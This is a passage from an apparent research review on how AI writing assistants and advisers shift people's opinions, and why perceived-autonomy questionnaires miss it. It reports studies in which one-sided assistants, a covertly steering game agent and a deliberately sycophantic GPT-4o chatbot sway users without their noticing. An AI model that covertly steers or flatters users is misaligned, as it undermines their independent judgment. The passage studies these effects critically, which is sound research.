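Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) repeated the trick during a Swedish general election, in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*. They changed people's answers to questions that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, so that the completed survey placed each person in the opposing camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changed answers, and 92% accepted the resulting score as their own. When asked again how they would vote, 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, though that does not mean they would vote differently.

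In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that people's real opinions moved toward the altered answers and were still closer to them a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people whom the researchers asked to give arguments for the altered answers than among those who only confirmed them. This result is the most relevant to co-writing, where people accept a sentence and then support it with their own examples.

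The choice-blindness experiments are an imperfect comparison for AI suggestions, because their participants believe they chose something they didn't, whereas a writer who presses the tab key really does choose the suggested sentence. Editing tools, which the Oxford researchers found can change a text's position, are a closer match. Someone who asks an AI to polish a comment and gets back one with a slightly different stance is much like the participants whose survey was altered. If she responds as they did, she will often post the comment and, if challenged, defend it. But the Oxford study did not measure whether writers noticed the changes.

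Careful questioning can also help people notice a switch. Claire Petitmengin, Anne Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, but for some choices an expert interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. In these cases, participants detected 80% of the switches. The researchers agree that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but conclude that they can become aware with the right kind of attention.

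The result doesn't show whether the interviews gave people access to the process itself. Describing a face at length may just fix it in memory, making a switch easier to spot. Replaying the writing sessions seems to have helped in a similar way, but nobody gets that help while answering an email.

### Trusting one's own thoughts and other people's behavior

People are often better at seeing influence in others than in themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this pattern in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), proposing that people expect a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves. His evidence consisted of anecdotes and a few small, informal experiments, but the pattern also appears in the trolley experiment, where 80% of participants thought they would have made the same judgment without advice, while 67% thought the other participants would have.

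Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) argue in *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* that people judge whether others are biased by what they do, but judge themselves by looking inward for signs of bias, such as an intention to be unfair or a feeling of being swayed. Bias rarely leaves such signs, so people find none and conclude that they are unbiased. Pronin and Kugler call this reliance on one's own thoughts the introspection illusion.

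To test whether people rely on their own thoughts simply because they can't see other people's, Pronin and Kugler let observers see the thoughts of the person they were judging. The observers still thought that person more biased than themselves. Participants stopped claiming to be less biased than others only after they had learned how much nonconscious processes affect judgment.

Nisbett and Wilson had come across similar answers. In an experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, participants took a harmless pill before a series of electric shocks. Those who believed the pill caused a racing heart and trembling hands accepted four times as much current as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only 3 of the 12 said they had reasoned this way. When the researchers explained the theory, participants typically found it interesting and thought many people probably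 reacted that way, but that they themselves had not.

The pattern isn't universal. In a similar experiment, people with insomnia took pills they believed would make them either more alert or more relaxed. When the researchers explained their theory afterwards, participants hardly believed it applied to anyone. In other experiments, people denied that the presence of bystanders made them slower to help someone in distress, and observers who heard about the experiments didn't expect bystanders to affect others either.

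In the trolley experiment, even if participants had judged themselves no more generously than they judged the others, about two thirds would still have denied any influence. Most of the denial therefore seems to come from a belief that advice doesn't decide anyone's moral judgments, which fits Nisbett and Wilson's account better than Pronin and Kugler's.

The introspection illusion predicts that AI users will look for a feeling of pressure and treat its absence as evidence that nothing influenced them. One of the writers interviewed for *Reactive Writers* reasoned this way. The illusion also suggests that teaching people about nonconscious influence would make them less sure they are immune to it. That might improve their reports without protecting their opinions. In the 2026 co-writing experiment, warnings about the assistant's bias did not reduce the shift in participants' opinions. And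 people who accept that they are as easily influenced as anyone else still won't know from that which of their opinions to correct.

### Writing the sentence, and being free to delete it

Writing something down may change a person's opinion in a way that reading it does not. According to self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s and 1970s, people partly learn what they think by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. Someone unsure what she thinks of social media sees that she has written a paragraph criticizing it and concludes that she must be critical of it.

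If someone had forced her to write the paragraph, neither she nor an outsider would conclude that she believed it. In experiments like Bem and McConnell's, people who were coerced or generously paid to argue against their own views kept their original opinions, while those who believed they had chosen freely shifted toward what they had written. Other psychologists think this shift happens because people feel uncomfortable about having freely argued for something they don't believe, and change the belief to relieve the discomfort. On either account, the feeling of free choice is part of what makes the opinion change.

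The feeling of having chosen freely is also partly mistaken. In these experiments, the researchers got people to agree to write an essay while believing the choice was theirs. Nisbett and Wilson repeat the psychologist Harold Kelley's point that the effect could never occur if participants realized how much the experimenter's social pressure influenced their behavior. They would attribute the essay to the pressure and keep their opinion.

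A writing assistant provides similar conditions without any deception. The writer can reject any suggestion, so each sentence she accepts is her own choice. If self-perception is at work, software that inserted the same sentences into her post without her approval should make her feel less free but change her opinion less. Writers who feel freer would then tend to change their opinions more.

Jakesch and colleagues think self-perception is probably part of the explanation for their result, and note that the assistant strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions. This is weak support, because people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more of its suggestions. The 2026 experiments pose a bigger problem for this explanation. Writers who accepted none of the AI's words still moved toward its side, and they could not have inferred their opinion from accepted sentences.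 They may have inferred it from sentences they typed themselves after taking up the AI's ideas, but then the assistant must have influenced them before they had any writing to observe.

Control over the text also gives writers a reason to deny that the AI influenced them, as it did for one person Bhat and colleagues interviewed. Each decision to accept or reject a suggestion is easy to remember, and together these decisions look like good evidence that the writer was in charge.

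Rejecting suggestions doesn't remove a slant unless the writer rejects a larger share of those on the side the assistant favors. Suppose an assistant makes 20 suggestions, of which 18 criticize social media and 2 defend it. A writer who carefully considers each one and keeps half of each kind has rejected ten suggestions, but she ends up with nine critical points and one favorable point, the same ratio as before. To end up with equal numbers, she would have to reject at least 16 of the 18 critical suggestions, and she has no reason to do this if she finds many of them true.

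Nisbett and Wilson describe a confusion that may make a writer influenced by AI more certain of her independence. People have private knowledge of what they were paying attention to, what they intended and what came to mind, and they mistake it for knowledge of how they reached a judgment. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson claimed to know how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. This was probably true, but it didn't explain how he had remembered his uncle's name. Similarly, a writer may truthfully report that she considered an AI's suggestion and agreed with it, but this doesn't explain why she was considering that point at all.

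### An honest change of mind

The writer may also have reasoned well. She may have read a point that was new to her, correctly judged it to be good, and changed her opinion by a sensible amount. A few minutes later she remembers the point but not its source, or she remembers the source but doesn't count learning a fact as being influenced. The students in the busing discussions seem to have seen it this way, since many said the discussion had broadened their awareness. They were still wrong about their original position, so sensible learning and faulty memory can occur together.

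This account plausibly explains why debriefing failed in the 2026 co-writing experiment. Learning that an assistant is biased gives the writer reason to suspect that she has heard only one side, but it doesn't show that the assistant's arguments are false. To correct for the missing arguments, she would have to think of them herself.

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains the whole effect, partly because writers mostly didn't notice the assistant's slant. But people can learn from a source without noticing that it is one-sided. The weaker effect of the fixed list of arguments in the 2026 study is better evidence for their doubt, though not conclusive.

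The trolley follow-up is harder to reconcile with this account, because ChatGPT's recommendation had about as much effect without reasons as with them. A bare recommendation could still inform a reader, as evidence of what a sensible judge would say, but some people may have just deferred to the adviser. Jakesch and colleagues considered whether people who co-wrote with an assistant similarly adopted its view to meet its expectations, as they might with a person, but found little sign of this in the writers' comments.

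Experiments could separate these explanations because they predict different results. If writers are learning from new arguments, those who already know all the arguments should barely change their opinions, and labeling each idea in the finished post with its source should let people report the influence accurately without changing their opinions. If they are inferring their opinions from their own behavior, being free to refuse a sentence should affect their opinions more than whether its argument is new. If they are misremembering their earlier view, they should still do so when every suggestion carries a label, but correct themselves when they see their original answer.

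The 2023 and 2026 co-writing experiments were designed to test whether opinions shift, and Jakesch and colleagues say further research will have to identify how. They think the influence was at least partly subconscious, but people would probably also fail to report it if they had learned something and forgotten the source.

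## What do perceived-autonomy scales measure?

Perceived-autonomy questionnaires mostly measure how much pressure and choice people felt. People are bad at tracing what changed their views, but they are better at saying whether they felt pressured at the time. Psychologists developed these questionnaires to study motivation, and researchers who evaluate AI tools have since adapted them.

### The theory behind the questions

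The best-known scales come from Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling able and effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). People whose lives satisfy these needs are more motivated and do better, while frustrated needs lead to distress. *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (Peters, Calvo and Ryan, 2018) applies the theory to software. It uses "autonomy" as Deci and Ryan do, to mean acting willingly rather than being independent.

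They cite four decades of research supporting the theory, including a pooled analysis of 184 studies of health behavior. In one experiment they describe, researchers tested an exercise video game with and without a feature meant to support autonomy. The feature affected how much players enjoyed the game and wanted to play again, and players' ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for the link. This fits the theory, but players may instead have rated the game as freer because they were having more fun.

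Peters and colleagues also call the three needs safe design targets, because nobody can feel "too willing" to act. That makes sense if the aim is to keep people motivated, but it is less reassuring when a tool supplies arguments, as it did for the resident who voted to close her main street.

### From answers to a score

Laboratory researchers often use the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* (2022), a set of 45 statements that participants rate after a task from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (very true). The statements form seven subscales, and researchers pick the ones they need. Only the interest and enjoyment subscale counts as a measure of intrinsic motivation itself, which means wanting to do something for its own sake. Perceived choice is a separate subscale that, according to the theory, should predict intrinsic motivation.

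The perceived-choice subscale has seven statements. Two express choice, such as "I did this activity because I wanted to", and five express its absence, such as "I felt like I had to do this". Researchers reverse the five negative statements by subtracting each answer from 8, so that a high number always means more choice, and then average all seven. Suppose someone answers 6 to both positive statements and 2, 1, 3, 1 and 2 to the negative ones. The negative answers become 6, 7, 5, 7 and 6, the total is 43, and the score is 43 / 7, or about 6.1.

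All seven statements are about whether she chose to do the activity, not what she concluded while doing it. A volunteer in a co-writing experiment who was glad to take part should score close to 7 whichever side her assistant took. A shorter version of the inventory includes a statement about the experience during the task, "I felt like I was doing what I wanted to do", but that too describes a feeling of willingness and not where an opinion came from.

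Other scales are about a person's life or job as a whole. In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) measured the satisfaction and the frustration of the three needs with separate items in their Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale. Its autonomy items cover whether people feel choice and freedom in what they take on, and whether they feel forced into things they would not choose. The distinction is useful for judging software, because a tool that gives a writer few meaningful choices may leave her need for autonomy unsatisfied without bothering her, while one that keeps interrupting her with rewrites frustrates that need.

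*Basic Psychological Needs at Work Scale* (Ryan, 2016) adapts the questions for employees, who rate their feelings about their job over the past four weeks from 1 to 7. The instructions remind them that their supervisor will never know how they responded. Researchers can combine the six scores into a single total, combine them into overall satisfaction and overall frustration, or analyze each need separately. Two studies that use the same questions can therefore report main scores that measure different things.

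Peters and colleagues wrote versions of these scales for technology. Their model, METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), separates several levels at which a product can affect the three needs, including the decision to adopt it, the interface, the tasks people use it for, and their lives overall. For example, a video app might give its users plenty of options on the screen and still take up more of their evenings than they would like.

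The paper's appendix opens with the *Autonomy and Competence in Technology Adoption Questionnaire (ACTA)*, which covers people's reasons for starting to use a product, such as expecting to enjoy it or having to use it for work. Separate questionnaires follow for the interface, the task and life overall. Users rate the statements from 1 to 5. The interface questionnaire has five on autonomy:

- "The technology provides me with useful options and choices"
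- "I can get the technology to do the things I want it to"
- "I feel pressured by the technology" (reversed)
- "The technology feels intrusive" (reversed)
- "The technology feels controlling" (reversed)

A writing assistant like the one in Jakesch and colleagues' 2023 experiment could score well on this list even if every option it offered favored the same side.

The questionnaire on life overall comes closer to measuring causes, with the reverse-scored statement "The technology ends up making me do things I don't want to do". But it covers only unwanted effects, so someone who changed her mind because of the technology and is happy with the change could truthfully answer "not true at all".

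### What the statistics establish

Researchers usually support such a scale with two kinds of evidence. The first is reliability, and in particular internal consistency, the extent to which people who score high on one item also score high on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For items whose answers vary equally, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}},$$

where $k$ is the number of items and $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation between pairs of them. Alpha is 0 if the items are unrelated and 1 if they all move together perfectly.

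Peters and colleagues had 400 people fill out the METUX questionnaires about Facebook, Google Docs, a music streaming service or a fitness band. Alphas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. The five interface items on autonomy reached 0.67, which corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.29. The researchers call this satisfactory, but it is toward the low end, perhaps because having useful options and finding an interface intrusive are somewhat different things.

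Factor analysis, the other common kind of evidence, sorts items into groups whose answers rise and fall together. It gives each item a loading, a number that shows how strongly the item belongs to a group. The Intrinsic Motivation Inventory generally includes only items that loaded at least 0.6 on their own subscale and no more than 0.4 on any other. This is good evidence that participants distinguish having a choice from enjoying a task or feeling tense about it.

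Alpha and factor analysis both compare answers with other answers. If a researcher asked people seven slightly different questions about how tall they think they are, alpha would be very high and factor analysis would find a single factor, whether or not anyone knew their height. Asking nearly the same question twice also raises alpha. The perceived-choice subscale includes both "I felt like I had to do this" and "I did this activity because I had to", and according to the inventory's notes, items within a subscale overlap considerably.

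To test whether a score is valid, researchers have to compare it with something other than more answers from the same questionnaire. In reported comparisons for effort and interest, self-reports and behavior often correlate at only about 0.4, which means that one accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other. Those comparisons didn't include perceived choice.

The notes also include a caution from an experiment in which Ryan, Richard Koestner and Deci observed whether people continued an activity once they were free to stop. Among participants who felt that their self-worth depended on doing well, some persisted because they felt driven to, and their persistence did not correlate with how interesting they said the activity was. The researchers concluded that they could be confident someone was intrinsically motivated only if behavior and self-report agreed. So the scales' developers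 did not trust the scores alone, even as a measure of motivation.

In the METUX pilot study, Peters and colleagues found that people who felt autonomous when using a product's interface also tended to feel autonomous in the tasks they did with it (a correlation of 0.52) and in their lives as a result of using it (0.61). They presented this as early evidence and planned a fuller validation. The pilot did not compare these feelings with behavior. For an AI that gives advice, the relevant behavior would be the judgment a person reaches.

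### One button or six

Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) controlled how much choice people had when supervising drones, so their experiment is a good test of whether the scores respond to a real restriction. In *Give Me a Choice*, 274 people watched ten simulated flights of a delivery drone. At the end of each, something went wrong, such as a strong wind or a failing battery, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one of six actions, such as flying higher or landing at once. For some participants, a simulated AI grayed out the actions it did not recommend, leaving four, two or only one. The action that would save the drone remained available in every flight except the last, where every action led to a crash.

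Participants rated two statements about autonomy from 1 to 7. One was that the available actions restricted them so much that "I can hardly make my own decisions" (reverse-scored). The other was "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently".

People with only one available action felt less autonomous than each of the other groups (*p* < 0.001). After the first flight, people with all six actions scored about 0.45 points higher than those with one, a difference that chance could explain. The gap grew to about 0.95 points after the fifth flight and stayed near that size. People with one action also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six. They made the best decisions, but only because the single remaining action was the right one.

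The scores therefore reflected a real loss of choice, which Faas and colleagues would have underestimated if they had asked only once, at the start. But having four or six actions instead of two seems to have added little to how free people felt. People left with two, after the AI had removed the other four, felt about as free as those who could choose any of the six. Faas and colleagues see an ethical problem here, because if a little choice is enough to keep people feeling autonomous, a company could give its staff "pseudo-choices" that change nothing important.

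Among people with at least two actions, each extra point on the autonomy scale went with about five more correct decisions per hundred. Faas and colleagues take this as support for the idea that feeling autonomous improves performance. But performing well could just as well make people feel more autonomous. Participants learned whether the drone had crashed before they filled out the questionnaire, and a crash would give them good reason to doubt that they could prevent crashes. The word "independently" in the statement also departs from the theory that inspired it, which separates autonomy from independence.

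### A second option

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) adapted the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory for a study of exercise advice in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their 628 participants read descriptions of fictional people and judged which of seven exercises was best for each, first without help, then with an AI in 14 cases, and then without help again. The AI was correct about 71% of the time.

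The researchers compared several ways of presenting the AI's advice. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and the reasons for it. Others saw the recommendation next to an alternative that "many people" would supposedly choose, with an explanation of why the AI's choice was better. Another group chose first, then saw what the AI recommended and why. A control group had no AI.

Participants rated four statements about choice on a scale from 1 to 5. Three were about freedom, such as "I recommended exercises in the way I wanted to". The fourth asked whether they felt "strongly influenced by the AI". The researchers reversed the scores for the fourth statement, then averaged all four.

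People who saw the AI's recommendation alongside an alternative felt more autonomous than people who saw only the recommendation, and about as autonomous as people with no AI. But they didn't resist the AI's mistakes any better. When its advice was wrong, people who saw only the recommendation followed it 58% of the time. Those who also saw an alternative followed it 58% of the time when a model of typical human choices had picked the alternative, and 54% when the researchers had picked it at random. With groups this size, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but a large one is unlikely.

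Buçinca and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative on the screen was even worse, so comparing the two could not lead anyone to the right answer. A second option that was sometimes correct might have helped more. The experiment still shows that adding an option can raise perceived autonomy without reducing how often people follow bad advice.

Displaying an alternative made people feel freer, but it also influenced their choices. Participants who rejected the AI's recommendation were much more likely to choose the displayed alternative than people who had not seen it, whether the alternative was random or carefully chosen.

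Among people who received AI advice, only one group had to decide before seeing it, yet that group gave some of the lowest autonomy scores. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this, because an AI that criticizes every decision may come across as a micromanager. People may stop using a tool that makes them feel less autonomous, so the scores do matter. But a designer who went by the scores alone would drop the only version that gave people a chance to think before they saw any advice. That chance did not help much in this experiment, and people in the group followed wrong advice 59% of the time.

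Buçinca and colleagues also compared individual scores with behavior. People who felt more autonomous were slightly less likely to follow wrong advice (*r* = −0.15), but they were also slightly less accurate overall (*r* = −0.15), presumably because they followed good advice less often. Each correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Some of the relationship may come from the statement about influence, because participants who often picked the AI's suggestion know that they did.

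### Steering people without telling them

A third study, Nakahashi and Yamada's *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent* (2021), kept the amount of steering almost constant and changed how visible it was. In a maze game, 100 people in Japan each worked with a computer-controlled partner to trap a target from both sides. There were two targets, and people found it hard to tell which was easier to catch, but the partner could work this out.

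Each participant played with three kinds of partner. One supported whatever the person seemed to be aiming for. Another openly indicated the better target. The third gave no such signal but moved in a way that made its target easy to guess, for instance by taking the upper path when the upper target was better. After each set of games, participants answered four questions on a seven-point scale. The question about autonomy was "Did you feel that you had the initiative when working with this agent?"

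Implicit and open guidance both led people to catch the better target more often than the merely supportive partner did, with no significant difference between the two. Yet participants felt they had more of the initiative when the guidance was implicit. Implicit guidance resembles a nudge, the behavioral economists' term for a change in how options appear that steers people without taking any option away.

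The difference may not come entirely from the guidance being hidden. The open version also put extra information on the screen, which Nakahashi and Yamada suspect made it more tiresome to use. Participants were not necessarily mistaken, either, since they worked out the plan for themselves and the partner's aim was the same as theirs. By the theory's definition of autonomy, they may well have acted more autonomously. But a partner designed to steer them toward the worse target could have used the same method, and there is no obvious reason why they would have felt less in charge.

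Nakahashi and Yamada call their survey questions "general and subjective" and recommend adding objective measures. They propose, for example, counting how often a player's moves suggest that she has switched targets, since frequent switching could mean that someone else is affecting her plans. This would come closer to measuring influence, but it would miss a player whose partner steered her from the first move, because she would never need to switch.

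### Freedom and influence in one average

The scales in these studies share a name but cover different things. Some of their items are about how people felt, and some are about what caused their choices.

| Item | Source | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| "I felt like I had to do this" | Intrinsic Motivation Inventory | Felt pressure to do the task at all |
| "The technology feels controlling" | METUX interface questionnaire | Felt pressure from the tool |
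| "I can get the technology to do the things I want it to" | METUX interface questionnaire | How well the tool works for the user |
| "The technology ends up making me do things I don't want to do" | METUX life questionnaire | A cause, but only of unwanted actions |
| "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently" | Faas and colleagues | Independence, and confidence in one's ability |
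| "I was free to choose the exercises I thought were best suited" | Buçinca and colleagues | Felt freedom |
| "strongly influenced by the AI" | Buçinca and colleagues | A cause of one's choices |
| "Did you feel that you had the initiative" | Nakahashi and Yamada | Felt freedom, or who led whom |

Averaging items about freedom with items about causes mixes perceived autonomy with reported influence. In the exercise study, one participant might give 5 out of 5 to all three statements about freedom and to the one about being strongly influenced by the AI. The last answer becomes 1 when reversed, so her score is (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 4. Another participant might give 4 to each statement about freedom and 2 to the one about influence, which becomes 4 when reversed, so her score is also 4. Yet the first participant felt completely free and reports that the AI had a large effect on her, while the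 second felt a little less free and reports that it had hardly any.

A difference between groups is ambiguous in the same way. If a redesign raises the average by half a point, people may feel freer, or they may feel as free as before and rate the AI's influence two points lower, either because it influenced them less or because they no longer notice. If a comparison group without AI answered the statement about influence, its members could truthfully only disagree strongly, which would raise their scores however free they felt.

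Internal consistency wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Suppose the three statements about freedom correlate at 0.6 with one another, and the statement about influence correlates at only 0.1 with each of them. The average correlation is 0.35, which gives an alpha of 0.68, slightly higher than that of the METUX interface items on autonomy. A researcher who reported only this overall figure would miss the problem, but one who recalculated alpha with each item dropped would notice that it rises to 0.82 without the influence statement.

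Researchers can easily fix this by reporting the statement about influence separately. They could then use it as a crude measure of reported influence and compare it with how far people's choices actually shifted.

### What the scores can detect

Perceived-autonomy items that cover only felt freedom serve their original purpose reasonably well. The drone study shows that scores on these items change when a system leaves people nothing to decide, and that repeated questioning can reveal a growing sense of restriction. The items should also detect when an assistant pesters its users, or when an employer makes people use an assistant they dislike.

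Scores can also help detect a loss of motivation that performance figures don't show. In the drone study, the people with a single action performed best but found their work less meaningful. If that lasted for months, they might stop paying attention and fail to notice when the AI recommended the wrong action. Faas and colleagues did not find that the restriction made the task less fun, but participants used the system for only about ten minutes.

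It is less clear how sensitive the scores are to gentler steering. *More direction but less freedom* (2024), a study of task instructions, includes an online experiment with 121 students in which rules about how to do the task reduced their sense of freedom by *d* = 0.78, a large effect. Examples reduced it by only *d* = 0.22, not distinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.31). If the students were split evenly among rules, examples and neither, each group had about 40 people, so the true effect of examples could be anything from a slight increase in felt freedom to a reduction nearly as large as that of rules.

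A suggestion from a writing assistant is more like an example than a rule, since the writer can read it and do something else. If examples have little effect on how free people feel, perceived-autonomy scores will tend to stay high when an assistant influences people by offering ideas and fall when it gives orders.

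## Why can a high autonomy score not show that an interface preserves judgment?

A designer might accept that these scales measure how free people felt and still use them as a rough guide to causal independence. Whether this works depends on what makes the scores rise and fall. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because warming it makes the reading rise. Borsboom and his colleagues hold that researchers validating a test should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes.

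By this standard, an autonomy score is a valid measure of causal independence only if making people's conclusions more or less dependent on the AI changes how they answer the autonomy questions. Causal independence exists as long as there is a fact about what a person would have concluded if the AI had argued otherwise, even though nobody can observe it. The causal condition is harder to meet, because influence lowers the score only if the user notices it and experiences it as a loss of freedom.

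Autonomy scores do respond in some cases. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people felt less autonomous when the AI left them only one action, and their decisions did depend more on the AI. But they could easily see that buttons were missing. A better test would compare two assistants that look and behave alike, except that one gives arguments for both sides and the other for only one. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) recommend roughly this approach in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, which builds on Borsboom's account. They start from the interventionist theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first while leaving everything else alone would change the second. They also require the causal connection to be strong enough, so a score that falls only when a system removes nearly all choice would be a poor measure of the subtler dependence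 that a writing assistant creates.

Higgins and colleagues distinguish the validity a procedure could have from the validity of the particular scores it produces. This distinction applies to items such as "strongly influenced by the AI" from the exercise study. People might answer that item accurately if they had just watched the AI overturn their first choice, but their answers could be nearly worthless after ten minutes with an assistant whose slant they never noticed.

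### Influence that people do not notice

Suppose the town voting on whether to close its main street gives an assistant to 200 undecided people. It presents half of them with arguments for the closure and the other half with arguments against it. Afterwards, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second vote for the closure, and both groups rate their freedom at 6 out of 7 on average. The town then makes the assistant balanced, and the 40-point gap disappears. Nobody felt pushed before or after the change, so the average rating is still 6, even though the outcome the designer cares about has improved as much as possible.

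This example is invented, but most participants in the co-writing experiments called a one-sided assistant balanced. That evidence is indirect because they answered questions about the assistant, not items on a perceived-autonomy scale.

The investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues is a partial exception, because the groups whose rankings changed more also reported more influence. An autonomy scale with an item about influence might have detected the difference. But a designer who took participants' low opinion of the AI's advice as a sign of resistance would have been wrong. Participants who started further from the AI's ranking judged its advice less correct, yet moved more toward it, partly because they had more room to move.

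### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

A design change can also alter people's ratings while leaving most of the influence in place. A recent example is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter their users too much. The researchers recruited 2,800 people through Prolific and analyzed data from 2,610. Each participant had been in a real dispute, for example over excluding someone or meddling in another person's business. They discussed it over eight turns with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable.

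The four randomly assigned groups differed only in a banner that stayed above the chat. One group saw no banner. Another read that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third read that the chatbot was AI and that "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, said how much they thought they had been in the right, and rated three statements about repairing the relationship, such as "I should apologize for what happened."

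The table shows the effect of each banner as *d*, compared with no banner. If a warning protected people, it would lower the figure for being in the right and raise the figure for repair.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No reliable effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No reliable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
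| How objective it seemed | No reliable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No reliable effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its responses | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (not reliable) | −0.08 (not reliable) | −0.09 (not reliable) |
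| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 (not reliable) | +0.06 (not reliable) | −0.01 (not reliable) |

The explicit warnings made people somewhat more critical of the chatbot but did not reliably change what they thought about their own conduct. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may offer "a false sense of protection".

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The effects on ratings were small too, and the −0.11 for objectivity, which counts as an effect, barely differs from the −0.09 for being in the right, which does not. The researchers also decided in advance to accept a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the four results for the two explicit warnings on people's judgments of themselves, only the effect of the longest warning on willingness to repair met this standard. The other three did not rule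 out improvements of 0.17 to 0.20.

How much a 0.20 improvement matters depends on how much influence there was to remove. The experiment can't show this because every participant used the sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate from an earlier experiment, which used the same kind of chat with 800 people but randomly gave some of them a chatbot that disapproved of their actions. Those given the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points closer to "in the right" on a seven-point scale. The width of the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the effect was roughly *d* = 0.6. The explicit warnings removed an estimated seventh of that effect, and at most a third. By the same arithmetic, they removed between a third and two thirds of the extra trust. Sycophancy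 had a smaller effect on willingness to repair (about 0.26), and the shorter warning could still have reduced that effect substantially.

So most of the influence on people's sense of being right survived the warnings, while ratings of the chatbot changed proportionally more. Another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments shows this difference between ratings and influence more clearly. They told 801 people that a reply about an imagined dispute came from a person or from an AI, though the replies were the same. The AI label lowered trust in the adviser's morals by 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 7, and ratings of quality by 0.64 points. The researchers detected no effect of the label on how right participants thought they were, or on how much the flattering replies swayed them.

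Neither experiment measured perceived autonomy, so they support this step by analogy. The exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues supports it directly, because showing people a second option raised their autonomy scores, but they followed wrong advice as often as they did without it. A reminder that the decision belongs to the user, or a warning like those above, might also raise the scores, because people who continue after being told of the risk can reasonably feel that they chose to.

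Ibrahim and colleagues suggest some reasons why their warnings did so little. A warning may affect how people evaluate a chatbot when they stop to think about it, but flattery works by making them feel understood, and the warnings didn't reduce that feeling. People may also think a general warning is about others. Bias warnings also failed in the co-writing experiments, where the assistants supplied arguments rather than comfort, so feeling understood probably doesn't fully explain why warnings fail.

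### Designs that make people think first

Some designs may protect judgment but be less pleasant to use. In medicine, cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, interrupt quick judgments and make doctors think again. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

Participants on Mechanical Turk, a paid-task website, saw photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions and got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of the cases. The two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of them added a note when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds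 for it. Some people worked without AI. The analysis covered 199 participants, most of whom tried two designs.

When the AI was wrong, people followed it to the wrong ingredient 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% of the time with the forcing designs. People without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost with the ordinary designs.

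Overall, people did equally well with the two kinds of design (56% and 57%). If a quarter of the questions carried wrong advice, then when the advice was good, people must have picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67% with the forcing designs. That small difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the forcing designs mainly made people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Following the AI less is a gain in causal independence, but on these questions it did not improve accuracy.

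The forcing designs also got slightly worse ratings on five-point scales. People found them more complex (2.95 against 2.64), trusted them less (3.72 against 3.91) and were less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but chance could explain the last two differences. The clearer result is that individuals who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse on the questions where the AI was wrong.

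Later papers sometimes describe the trade-off more strongly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, summarizes the 2021 result as showing that the most effective designs were "often perceived as frustrating, complex, or cumbersome". The 2021 ratings clearly support only the complaint about complexity.

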